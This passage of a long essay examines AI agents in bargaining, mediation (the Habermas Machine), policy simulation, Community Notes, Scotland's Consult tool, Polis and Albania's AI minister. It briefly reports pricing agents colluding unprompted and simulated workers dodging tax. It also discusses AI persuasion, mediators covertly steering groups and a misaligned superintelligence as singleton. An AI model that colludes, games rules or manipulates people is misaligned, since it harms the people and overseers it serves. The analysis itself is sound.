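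A government that knew these figures could do even better by banning the smoke, which would save the $10. But if stopping the smoke cost $150, a ban would waste $50 a day. The case for bargaining is therefore strongest where officials can't find out what the harm and the remedy cost.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to cut the cost of searching, communicating and writing contracts, but they leave open whether people would be better off overall. Agents could weaken companies that profit from customers' confusion, for example by choosing the phone contract that suits a person's actual use. They could also flood employers with tailored job applications, which would make good candidates harder to find. An agent supplied by a shopping platform might steer its user towards whatever the platform prefers to sell. Shahidi and colleagues also caution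 that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but those differences largely persisted.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines a more ambitious system in which AI agents bargain on people's behalf. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a delivery truck is charged more to enter a street where a child has asthma, so it can either pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the other agents lower their prices to clear the road. Ten thousand residents could also form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting a factory's emissions.

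Prices reflect what people can pay as well as what they want. A poor farmer might sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash. Krier acknowledges this and proposes free basic agents for people on low incomes and equal votes on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. He also leaves it to democratic politics to decide who starts with which rights. A free agent would help the farmer negotiate, but he would still be short of money.

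Easier bargaining can also help people do harm. If agents can organise 10,000 residents against a factory, ten factories can also use them to work together against the residents. Pricing agents have already colluded in a simulated market without being told to.

### Why honest bargaining is hard

Even free bargaining can fail if people hide what they want. Suppose the agents collect the factory's $60 in equal shares from residents who say they value clean air. A resident who claims not to care saves about $0.06 a day and breathes the same air as everyone else. If more than 400 residents do this, clean air is worth less than $60 to the rest, so the smoke continues. More loyal agents could make this worse, because they would suggest the lie. Shahidi and colleagues likewise expect agents to withhold information from sellers to get better prices.

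Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining rule can solve this problem completely. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item and can't be sure that a deal is worthwhile. If both are free to walk away and there is no outside subsidy, no rule can produce a deal every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

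The loss can be substantial. If each side's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best possible rule produces a deal only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. This rule misses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the total gain, because the missed deals are the least valuable. Faster software would not help, because the theorem assumes that bargaining costs nothing.

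Large groups can do even worse. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when people can refuse to contribute to a shared benefit and hide how much they value it, the chance of a deal may fall towards zero as the group grows. AI agents would make it practical to include thousands of people in a negotiation, but hidden preferences obstruct agreement most in large groups.

Krier discusses a related problem, in which one homeowner demands an absurd price for accepting a new building. He suggests that homeowners privately enter the least they would accept, and that software turns these figures into a single offer with the same payment for everyone. He argues that homeowners would then do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating would not raise their own payment. That is true for most of the group but may not be for the person whose figure sets the price. If nine homeowners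 would accept $20,000 and the tenth needs $50,000, the common price has to be $50,000. By claiming to need $90,000, the tenth could gain an extra $40,000, at the risk that the developer withdraws.

His other remedies are more forceful. Homeowners who name very high prices would pay an annual tax on them. At a rate of 1%, someone who claimed $10 million would owe $100,000. A coalition that blocked a project would have to compensate the people who lost by it. These rules would discourage bluffing by charging people for refusing, which is consistent with the theorem. Somebody must have the power to collect the charge, so this kind of bargaining still depends on a government.

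### Monitoring agreements

An agreement to share a fishery or limit weapons is hard to keep if nobody can see who is cheating. AI has already made some cheating easier to see. In a 2024 study, Paolo and colleagues used AI to search satellite images of the sea from 2017 to 2021. About three-quarters of the industrial fishing vessels they found did not appear in public tracking systems. Many may have been fishing legally, since not every vessel has to broadcast its position, but inspectors could use maps of these vessels to decide where to look.

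Detecting violations has little effect unless they are penalized. In the test of pricing agents, enforced penalties prevented most of the severe collusion, while a written ban did not. For small commercial deals, Krier suggests that software could hold both sides' money and release it once they meet the terms. Rival states cannot settle a dispute over missiles this way, because no deposit would be large enough to deter a government that thought its survival was at stake.

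Software might also help rivals inspect each other without revealing secrets. Shahidi and colleagues describe a job applicant who wants to know about maternity leave but fears that asking will count against her. If both sides commit in advance to software agents that ask every permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers, she can find out without revealing her interest. An AI inspector could similarly examine a laboratory's confidential records and report only whether it was taking the agreed precautions, without showing rivals how their own progress compared. But each laboratory would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector, which is hardest for the rivals who most need that trust.

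### AI as a mediator

The best-known experiment on political disagreement used the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it from two language models and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Groups of about five people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted possible group statements, and the other predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts and showed the group the leading ones. The members ranked these, criticised the winner and voted on revised versions.

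The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who earned a bonus each time the group preferred their statement to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging about 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were amateurs with some training, so we can infer little from the result about how the machine would compare with a professional.

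The process also brought people's views closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, rose by about eight percentage points, which is equivalent to about four people in a hundred moving from the minority side to the majority. In one set of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. However, views converged by a similar amount in the rounds that a human mediator won, so the effect may come from this kind of mediation and not from AI specifically.

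The AI mediator does not seem to have sided with the majority, which is a risk for any mediator that seeks agreement. People with the minority view made up 29% of the groups on average, and an analysis of the wording estimated that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Outside judges saw no significant difference between the human and AI statements in whether they included the minority's view.

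Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. No law or budget depended on the outcome, so participants had little reason to bluff or please a party. The machine also did not check facts, so a group with false beliefs could agree on a false statement.

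*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe continuing disagreement. It is also unclear whether people would take part outside an experiment. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that some groups may be much less willing to accept AI mediation. A process that those groups avoided would not represent them, even if its statements were fair.

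*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) is a newer experiment that tested mediation in an angrier setting. In it, 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. An AI system played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had one of 50 amateur human mediators, and some had none. The AI mediators were significantly better than the humans at reducing negative emotion.

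The AI mediators also suggested more trades. The buyer cared most about the refund and fairly little about keeping the bad review up, while sellers on average cared a great deal about having it removed. Exchanging a refund for the review's withdrawal could therefore leave both better off than no deal. The evidence that AI mediators helped people achieve such gains was only marginally significant. It is also unclear how well the results apply to disputes between two people, since one side in every dispute was a machine.

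### Testing rules before using them

Some rules fail because people respond to them in ways that legislators did not foresee. Simulation could help reveal such responses in advance. In the AI Economist, a 2022 project, Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce created a small world in which simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses. A separate AI planner set income taxes and shared the revenue equally. The workers learned to earn more under each tax system while the planner learned to improve it. An early version scored 16% higher than a standard tax formula on a measure that multiplied productivity by equality. Some workers learned to dodge tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

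The second project, Democratic AI, tested its rules on real people. Koster and colleagues at DeepMind had four players decide how many of their coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. Some players started with far more coins than others.

The choice of rule matters because it changes how much players get back for each coin they give. If the fund is divided equally, a contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins, but the giver gets only 0.4 back, so selfish players keep their coins. If players receive money in proportion to what they gave, each coin returns 1.6 and everyone has a reason to contribute, but the rich stay rich. DeepMind trained its system on simulated players that imitated people, to find a rule that people would vote for. The resulting rule rewarded players for giving a large share of what they had, so a poor player could earn a good return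 with few coins, and it penalised those who gave little. It won majority votes against rules that represented familiar political positions, including equal division.

Researchers have since extended both projects. In 2025 Karten and colleagues built an "LLM Economist" with up to 100 simulated workers, each a language model with a profile based on American census data. Its planner found taxes that produced more total welfare in the simulation than the standard formula did. But a language model's prediction of how a nurse would respond to a tax may differ from what nurses do.

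A 2025 study by Koster and colleagues is more relevant to the commons. Players received resources from a shared pool and chose how much to return, and an AI system learned to divide the pool without letting it run out. It gave out more when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to players who returned little, a penalty much like the mild ones Ostrom found in successful communities. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the system's behaviour and that people could understand, and players preferred it to the original system. This suggests that AI could play a modest but practical role by proposing rules for people to examine, simplify and adopt.

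### Limits that better software does not remove

A group may not have a single preference for software to discover. Suppose three residents rank a park, a clinic and a road:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Clinic | Road |
| Ben | Clinic | Road | Park |
| Chloe | Road | Park | Clinic |

Two of the three prefer the park to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the road, and two prefer the road to the park. Whatever the town builds, a majority would rather have something else. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting methods have problems too. With three or more options, any method that can combine all possible individual rankings into one consistent group ranking has at least one of three serious faults: it sometimes overrides a unanimous preference, sometimes lets a third option change the order of two others, or always follows one person's ranking.

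Arrow's theorem also applies to the Habermas Machine. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up paper, explains that the machine can combine predicted rankings using the Schulze method, an established voting system. Under that method, the other drafts available can affect which of two statements ranks higher. Whoever trains the drafting model can therefore influence the result without interfering with the vote. Asking people how strongly they feel about the options, instead of how they rank them, avoids Arrow's theorem but may encourage them to exaggerate, according to the same paper.

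Friedrich Hayek identified another limit in 1945 when he argued that a central planner could never collect the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it concerns passing local circumstances. A shopkeeper, for example, may know that a delivery is late or that a customer will accept a substitute. People also often discover what they want only when they have to choose, so no questionnaire could have recorded it beforehand. More computing power would not supply this information.

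Krier uses Hayek's argument to oppose central control of AI, but the argument also applies to his personal agents. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that join debates on behalf of absent users. The agents learned about their users in interviews and then wrote opinions for them. The opinions were more alike when agents wrote them without consulting the user. Their average similarity was 0.745, where 1 means the same in content, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed the user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

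Longer profiles of the users did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been expressing the language model's usual view instead of the user's. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who agreed to an interview may have unusual views. Still, a thousand such agents could appear to represent a thousand people while adding little to what one agent would say.

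The limit Hayek described depends partly on how much information can be collected, and phones and sensors now record far more than any official could in 1945. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a house-hunting AI agent that detects that its user always prefers homes near parks, even if the user has never said so. But the company running the agent would hold an intimate record of what each person wants and how much they would pay, which would be valuable to anyone bargaining with that person.

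Enforcement is another limit. Krier says his system needs courts, because the trucking company might refuse to pay. He also accepts that bargaining cannot stop someone who wants to release a pathogen, and leaves that task to the state. But a government can break its own promises, since no court has authority over it. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make this politically damaging. They might in a country with elections and a free press, but they would have the least effect on the governments that most need restraint. Rival states have no common court, so better negotiating tools could help them reach an agreement on AI but could not make either side keep it.

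### One superintelligence in charge

The boldest proposal is to solve the enforcement problem by creating an authority that nobody could defy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a *singleton*. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system, provided that it could prevent threats to its supremacy. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) hopes for a benevolent superintelligence in this role, which he calls a Gardener.

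Alexander reasons that an authority with rivals is still caught in a multipolar trap. A king might suppress harmful competition at home, but Alexander expects the king's country would then struggle against less scrupulous ones. Only a ruler with no outside competitors could protect values that make a society weaker. He also thinks that if nobody builds a Gardener, the future may belong to a superintelligence with a worthless goal or to whatever competes best after people are obsolete.

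A singleton would remove some of the limits on bargaining. It could punish any broken agreement, including one between states. Since it could force people to take part, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would no longer rule out efficient deals. But it would still have to learn what people know and want, and decide whose preferences should prevail when they conflict. Bostrom's definition allows for a limited singleton that would prevent wars and engineered plagues but leave most decisions to markets and local governments. That would reduce the problem Hayek described, although an authority powerful enough to prevent every war could also exceed its limits.

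The most obvious objection is that the proposal requires engineers to solve the alignment problem first. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would be far more dangerous as the world's only government than as one company's product. Using a superintelligence to fix failing institutions would exchange many correctable problems for one technical problem that people might have only one chance to solve.

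Even perfect alignment would not settle whom the system obeys. If it obeyed its developers, they would rule the world, and no election, court or foreign power could remove them. If their rule became permanent, it could itself be an existential catastrophe. Alexander's defenders can answer that unrestrained competition could also destroy everything people value. That is a reason to want more coordination, but it does not show that all power must be in one place.

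The proposal could also make the race between developers more dangerous. A company or state that expects the first superintelligence to govern everyone has more reason to fear a rival's victory. In the race model, this fear counts as greater enmity, which tends to make a disaster more likely.

Krier prefers millions of personal agents, partly because he thinks the failure of one would not be a catastrophe and people could learn from it. This is an advantage over a singleton if the agents fail independently. But he expects many of them to come from a few large models, so they could share the same faults. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but one model was mainly responsible for it.

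Many of the harms that markets and states cause can be reduced without a Gardener, the superintelligence that Alexander hopes will govern in humanity's interest. Countries have cut smoking and air pollution while competing with each other, and the Montreal Protocol controlled CFCs without a world ruler. Alexander's argument is strongest where treaties fail. The race to build AI may prove to be such a case, but a superintelligence would come too late to prevent the race that produced it.

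## Attempts to use AI in public decisions, and who controls them

Governments and one large social network have tried to fix some of their own failures with AI systems much simpler than a superintelligence. Their success has depended partly on the software, and at least as much on what caused the failure and who controlled the system.

### AI-written corrections on X

A false claim on a social network is an externality, since the person who posts it gains attention while the people who believe it are harmed. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022 and laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking, according to Columbia Journalism Review. He relied instead on Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, so one political camp cannot get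 its notes displayed just by outnumbering the other.

The programme was short of writers. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote notes in 2024 and that the number mostly fell the following year. A good note helps everyone who reads the post, but its author is not paid. In September 2025, X therefore began accepting notes from AI systems, which any user may build. Human volunteers still rate the notes.

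Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes on display each day rose by 86% in about a year. They work for SpaceXAI, which owns X, and their AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X displayed in June 2026.

Outside evaluations appear at first to conflict. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, analysed seven months of public data and found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes by an AI writer they had built with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

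Both results can be correct. AI systems may write only about posts that users have already questioned, while people also write about posts that few others care about, which lowers the human average in R Street's figures. Comparing notes on the same posts removes this advantage for the AI notes. But waiting for users to flag a post made Li and Bakker's notes late, so the notes collected about half as many ratings. When they counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18 on X's helpfulness scale. Li and Bakker have published with X's staff, so they are not fully independent, but their data are public.

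The most common fault was needless correction. Among people who criticized a note, 37% called the AI note unnecessary, compared with 26% for human notes. Often the software had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The ratings also measure approval, not truth. Li and Bakker found that the AI notes cited more reliable sources on average, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the notes were accurate.

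### Consultation responses in Scotland

Governments that ask the public about a planned law may receive thousands of written replies, which take officials a long time to read. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the British government, built a tool called Consult to speed this up. Consult proposes themes for the replies to each question, officials correct the themes, and the tool then sorts the replies by theme.

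The Scottish Government was the first to use the software, for a consultation on lip fillers and other cosmetic procedures. Its *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. UKAuthority reports that experts also reviewed the replies by hand and agreed with the software in most cases.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, judged the tool generally good at sorting. According to a summary, Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, it achieved an F1 score of 0.76. This score combines *precision* (*P*), the share of the tool's labels that the experts accepted, with *recall* (*R*), the share of the experts' labels that the tool found:

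F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If precision and recall were both 76%, about a quarter of the tool's labels would be wrong by the experts' standard, and the tool would miss about a quarter of the experts' labels. The tool's disagreements with the experts hardly changed which themes ranked highest.

Makinson and colleagues belong to the team that built Consult, so their evaluation is not independent. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised more testing before deciding on wider use. A stable ranking of themes is also little evidence of how well the software handles rare replies. If one nurse among 2,000 people described an unusual injury, her reply might be the most useful one, but losing it would not change the ranking. Officials can look up individual replies, but the median review took 23 seconds, which leaves little time to question the software's output.

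Consult addresses a shortage of time. It can't make a minister who has already decided pay more attention to the public.

### Polis and the Uber dispute in Taiwan

Polis is an older system that uses statistics instead of a language model. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that have support in every group, much as X looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree.

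In August 2015 a Taiwanese project called vTaiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber, according to the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind the tool. Taxi drivers had to follow licensing rules that Uber's drivers did not. In their introduction to the poll, *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers asked people to begin each statement with "I feel" and told them they need not reply to one another. They said they wanted to find opinions that different groups shared, rather than count how many people held each one, and would then ask the transport ministry to respond.

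Participants agreed on some points, such as registering private cars that carry paying passengers. Audrey Tang, who helped to launch vTaiwan and later became digital minister, claimed on a website of her office, PDIS, that vTaiwan had "successfully resolved issues around Uber".

Later events make that hard to accept. Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016) reported that Taiwan's parliament raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger transport in December 2016 from T$150,000 to T$25 million, or about $780,000. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 and returned a few months later with licensed rental cars. When the ministry then drafted a rule aimed at that arrangement, Uber replied in *Service Continues* that it had no plans to become a taxi operator and that a fair resolution was "still some way off".

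The discussion may have improved the rules by giving officials a list of measures with broad support, though nobody knows what they would have written without it. But Polis could only reveal agreement that already existed among participants. Uber and the taxi companies were still competing for the same passengers, even with a shared statement about registration.

### Albania's AI minister

Corruption in public purchasing is a principal-agent problem, because officials spend other people's money and can take bribes for choosing a worse bidder. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and the job of overseeing public contracts. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

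A year later there was no result to evaluate. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Prosecutors had accused senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and prosecutors had not indicted anyone in the case. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) records that in a separate case, prosecutors indicted a deputy prime minister in October 2025 over contracts for a €190 million road tunnel.

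A court may reject the allegations against AKSHI, but if they are true, some of the people responsible for the anti-corruption system were corrupt.

### Why people may not adopt a tool that works

People who profit from a failure often care more about keeping it than the public cares about ending it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965. Suppose rigged contracts cost two million taxpayers €10 each and bring 20 insiders €1 million each. The public loses €20 million, as much as the insiders gain. But no taxpayer would spend more than €10 to stop the fraud, while each insider could spend hundreds of thousands of euros to protect it and still profit. If the insiders also decide which software the government buys, they may reject even a perfect fraud detector.

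Better information helps most when someone with the power to act lacks it. That was roughly the case in Scotland, where officials wanted to know what the replies contained. Albania seems to have a different problem. According to IntelliNews, prosecutors suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If so, he had already noticed that something was wrong, and he needed protection and a working court more than software.

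Leaders may also adopt a tool because it makes them look like reformers. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* describes Diella as a shortcut that lets Albania impress the European Union, which it hopes to join by 2030, without deeper reform. Rama could answer that digital services have reduced opportunities for small bribes by limiting face-to-face contact with officials. That is a reasonable argument for online forms, but it applies less well to large construction contracts, which involve fewer people and much more money.

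### From finding agreement to persuading

A tool that works well can also serve a different purpose from the one people accepted it for. Mediation software like the Habermas Machine can only help a group agree if it predicts which wording each member will accept. Its owner could use the same predictions to lead the group to a conclusion chosen in advance. If a property developer paid for mediation with its neighbours and every draft allowed the building, the neighbours could vote freely and sincerely approve the winning draft without ever seeing one that stopped the project.

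AI is already very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. Some returned for coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

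| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Volume seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

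In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in a text conversation with a stranger, and few voters would give a campaign that long. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics permanently, but it could matter just before a vote, and nobody yet knows how repeated conversations would affect opinions.

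The experiments tested persuasion, not mediation, so they don't show that AI mediators manipulate people. They do suggest limiting how much the AI in an official consultation writes and how fast, as a precaution. This would probably remove much of the AI's advantage in persuasion. A government could hardly impose the same limit on private messages.

### Tools that serve their owners

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could give its suppliers power even if every campaign had equal access to it, because the suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for. Persuasive AI could also help small charities compete with richer rivals. Which effect is larger depends on how many suppliers there are and how easily customers can switch between them.

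Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. SpaceXAI, which runs the largest AI writer, owns X, sets the quotas for all AI writers and has an interest in what people believe about its own products. Miller and colleagues say their writer uses the same public interface and faces the same limits as everyone else's. But they trained a version of the company's Grok model on Community Notes data, while X forbids developers to train large general models on its content. Competitors may therefore be unable to build an equally good writer.

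Human raters can reject a biased note, but they can only rate notes that exist. If the main AI writer regularly skipped misleading posts that favoured its owner, these omissions would be much harder to notice than a false correction. There is no evidence that SpaceXAI's writer does this. The company has published the software and the ratings, which makes such a bias easier to find, and people can still write notes on any post. In June 2026, 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal.

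Those volunteers are the best protection against the owner, but they could stop contributing. R Street found that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable until March 2026, so AI had not displaced them by then. But SpaceXAI's AI writer now submits the first note on 60% of the posts where it competes with others, and people may lose interest in writing a note when a machine has already written one.

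Public ownership would remove the commercial motive, but AKSHI is a public agency, and its officials stand accused of serving themselves.

### A checklist for proposed repairs

Five questions help to judge whether an AI system is likely to repair an institution. Albania is a useful test case because its government can still change its plan to bring AI into public purchasing. In the Media and Information Agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister gave the following autumn as the target.

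| Question | Answer for Albania |
|---|---|
| Which failure does the system address? | Officials steer contracts to bidders who bribe them |
| Is the cause missing information or opposed interests? | Mainly opposed interests, though prosecutors and losing bidders could use better records |
| Who can change the system? | AKSHI, the government that directs it, and the foreign supplier of the underlying model |
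| How do people find errors? | Under the latest plan, bidders can check the process by hand |
| Can the government withdraw it? | Yes, while it keeps staff who can run tenders without it |

The plan's weakest point is who controls the system. The Anti-Corruption Portal's *AI to Combat Corruption in Procurement in Albania* (2025) reports that AKSHI built Diella on Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service. A corrupt official could still steer a contract if he were able to alter the software's instructions or write a tender so that only one company qualified. An outside body, such as the state auditor, would have to approve changes and keep its own copy of the records.

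The arrangements for finding errors have improved. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama has announced a second system, Gjoni, for particular purchasing procedures. He also said that, contrary to the original idea, the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" and anyone with concerns could check it manually. Manual checks would help honest losing bidders if they can appeal safely and a court will hear them.

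The government could also test the system before relying on it by assigning similar tenders at random to the old or new procedure. Outsiders could then compare the number of bidders, the prices and the number of successful appeals. The test would miss some corruption because bribes are secret. But if AI-assisted tenders attracted no more bidders and produced no better prices, Albania would have little reason to keep the system.
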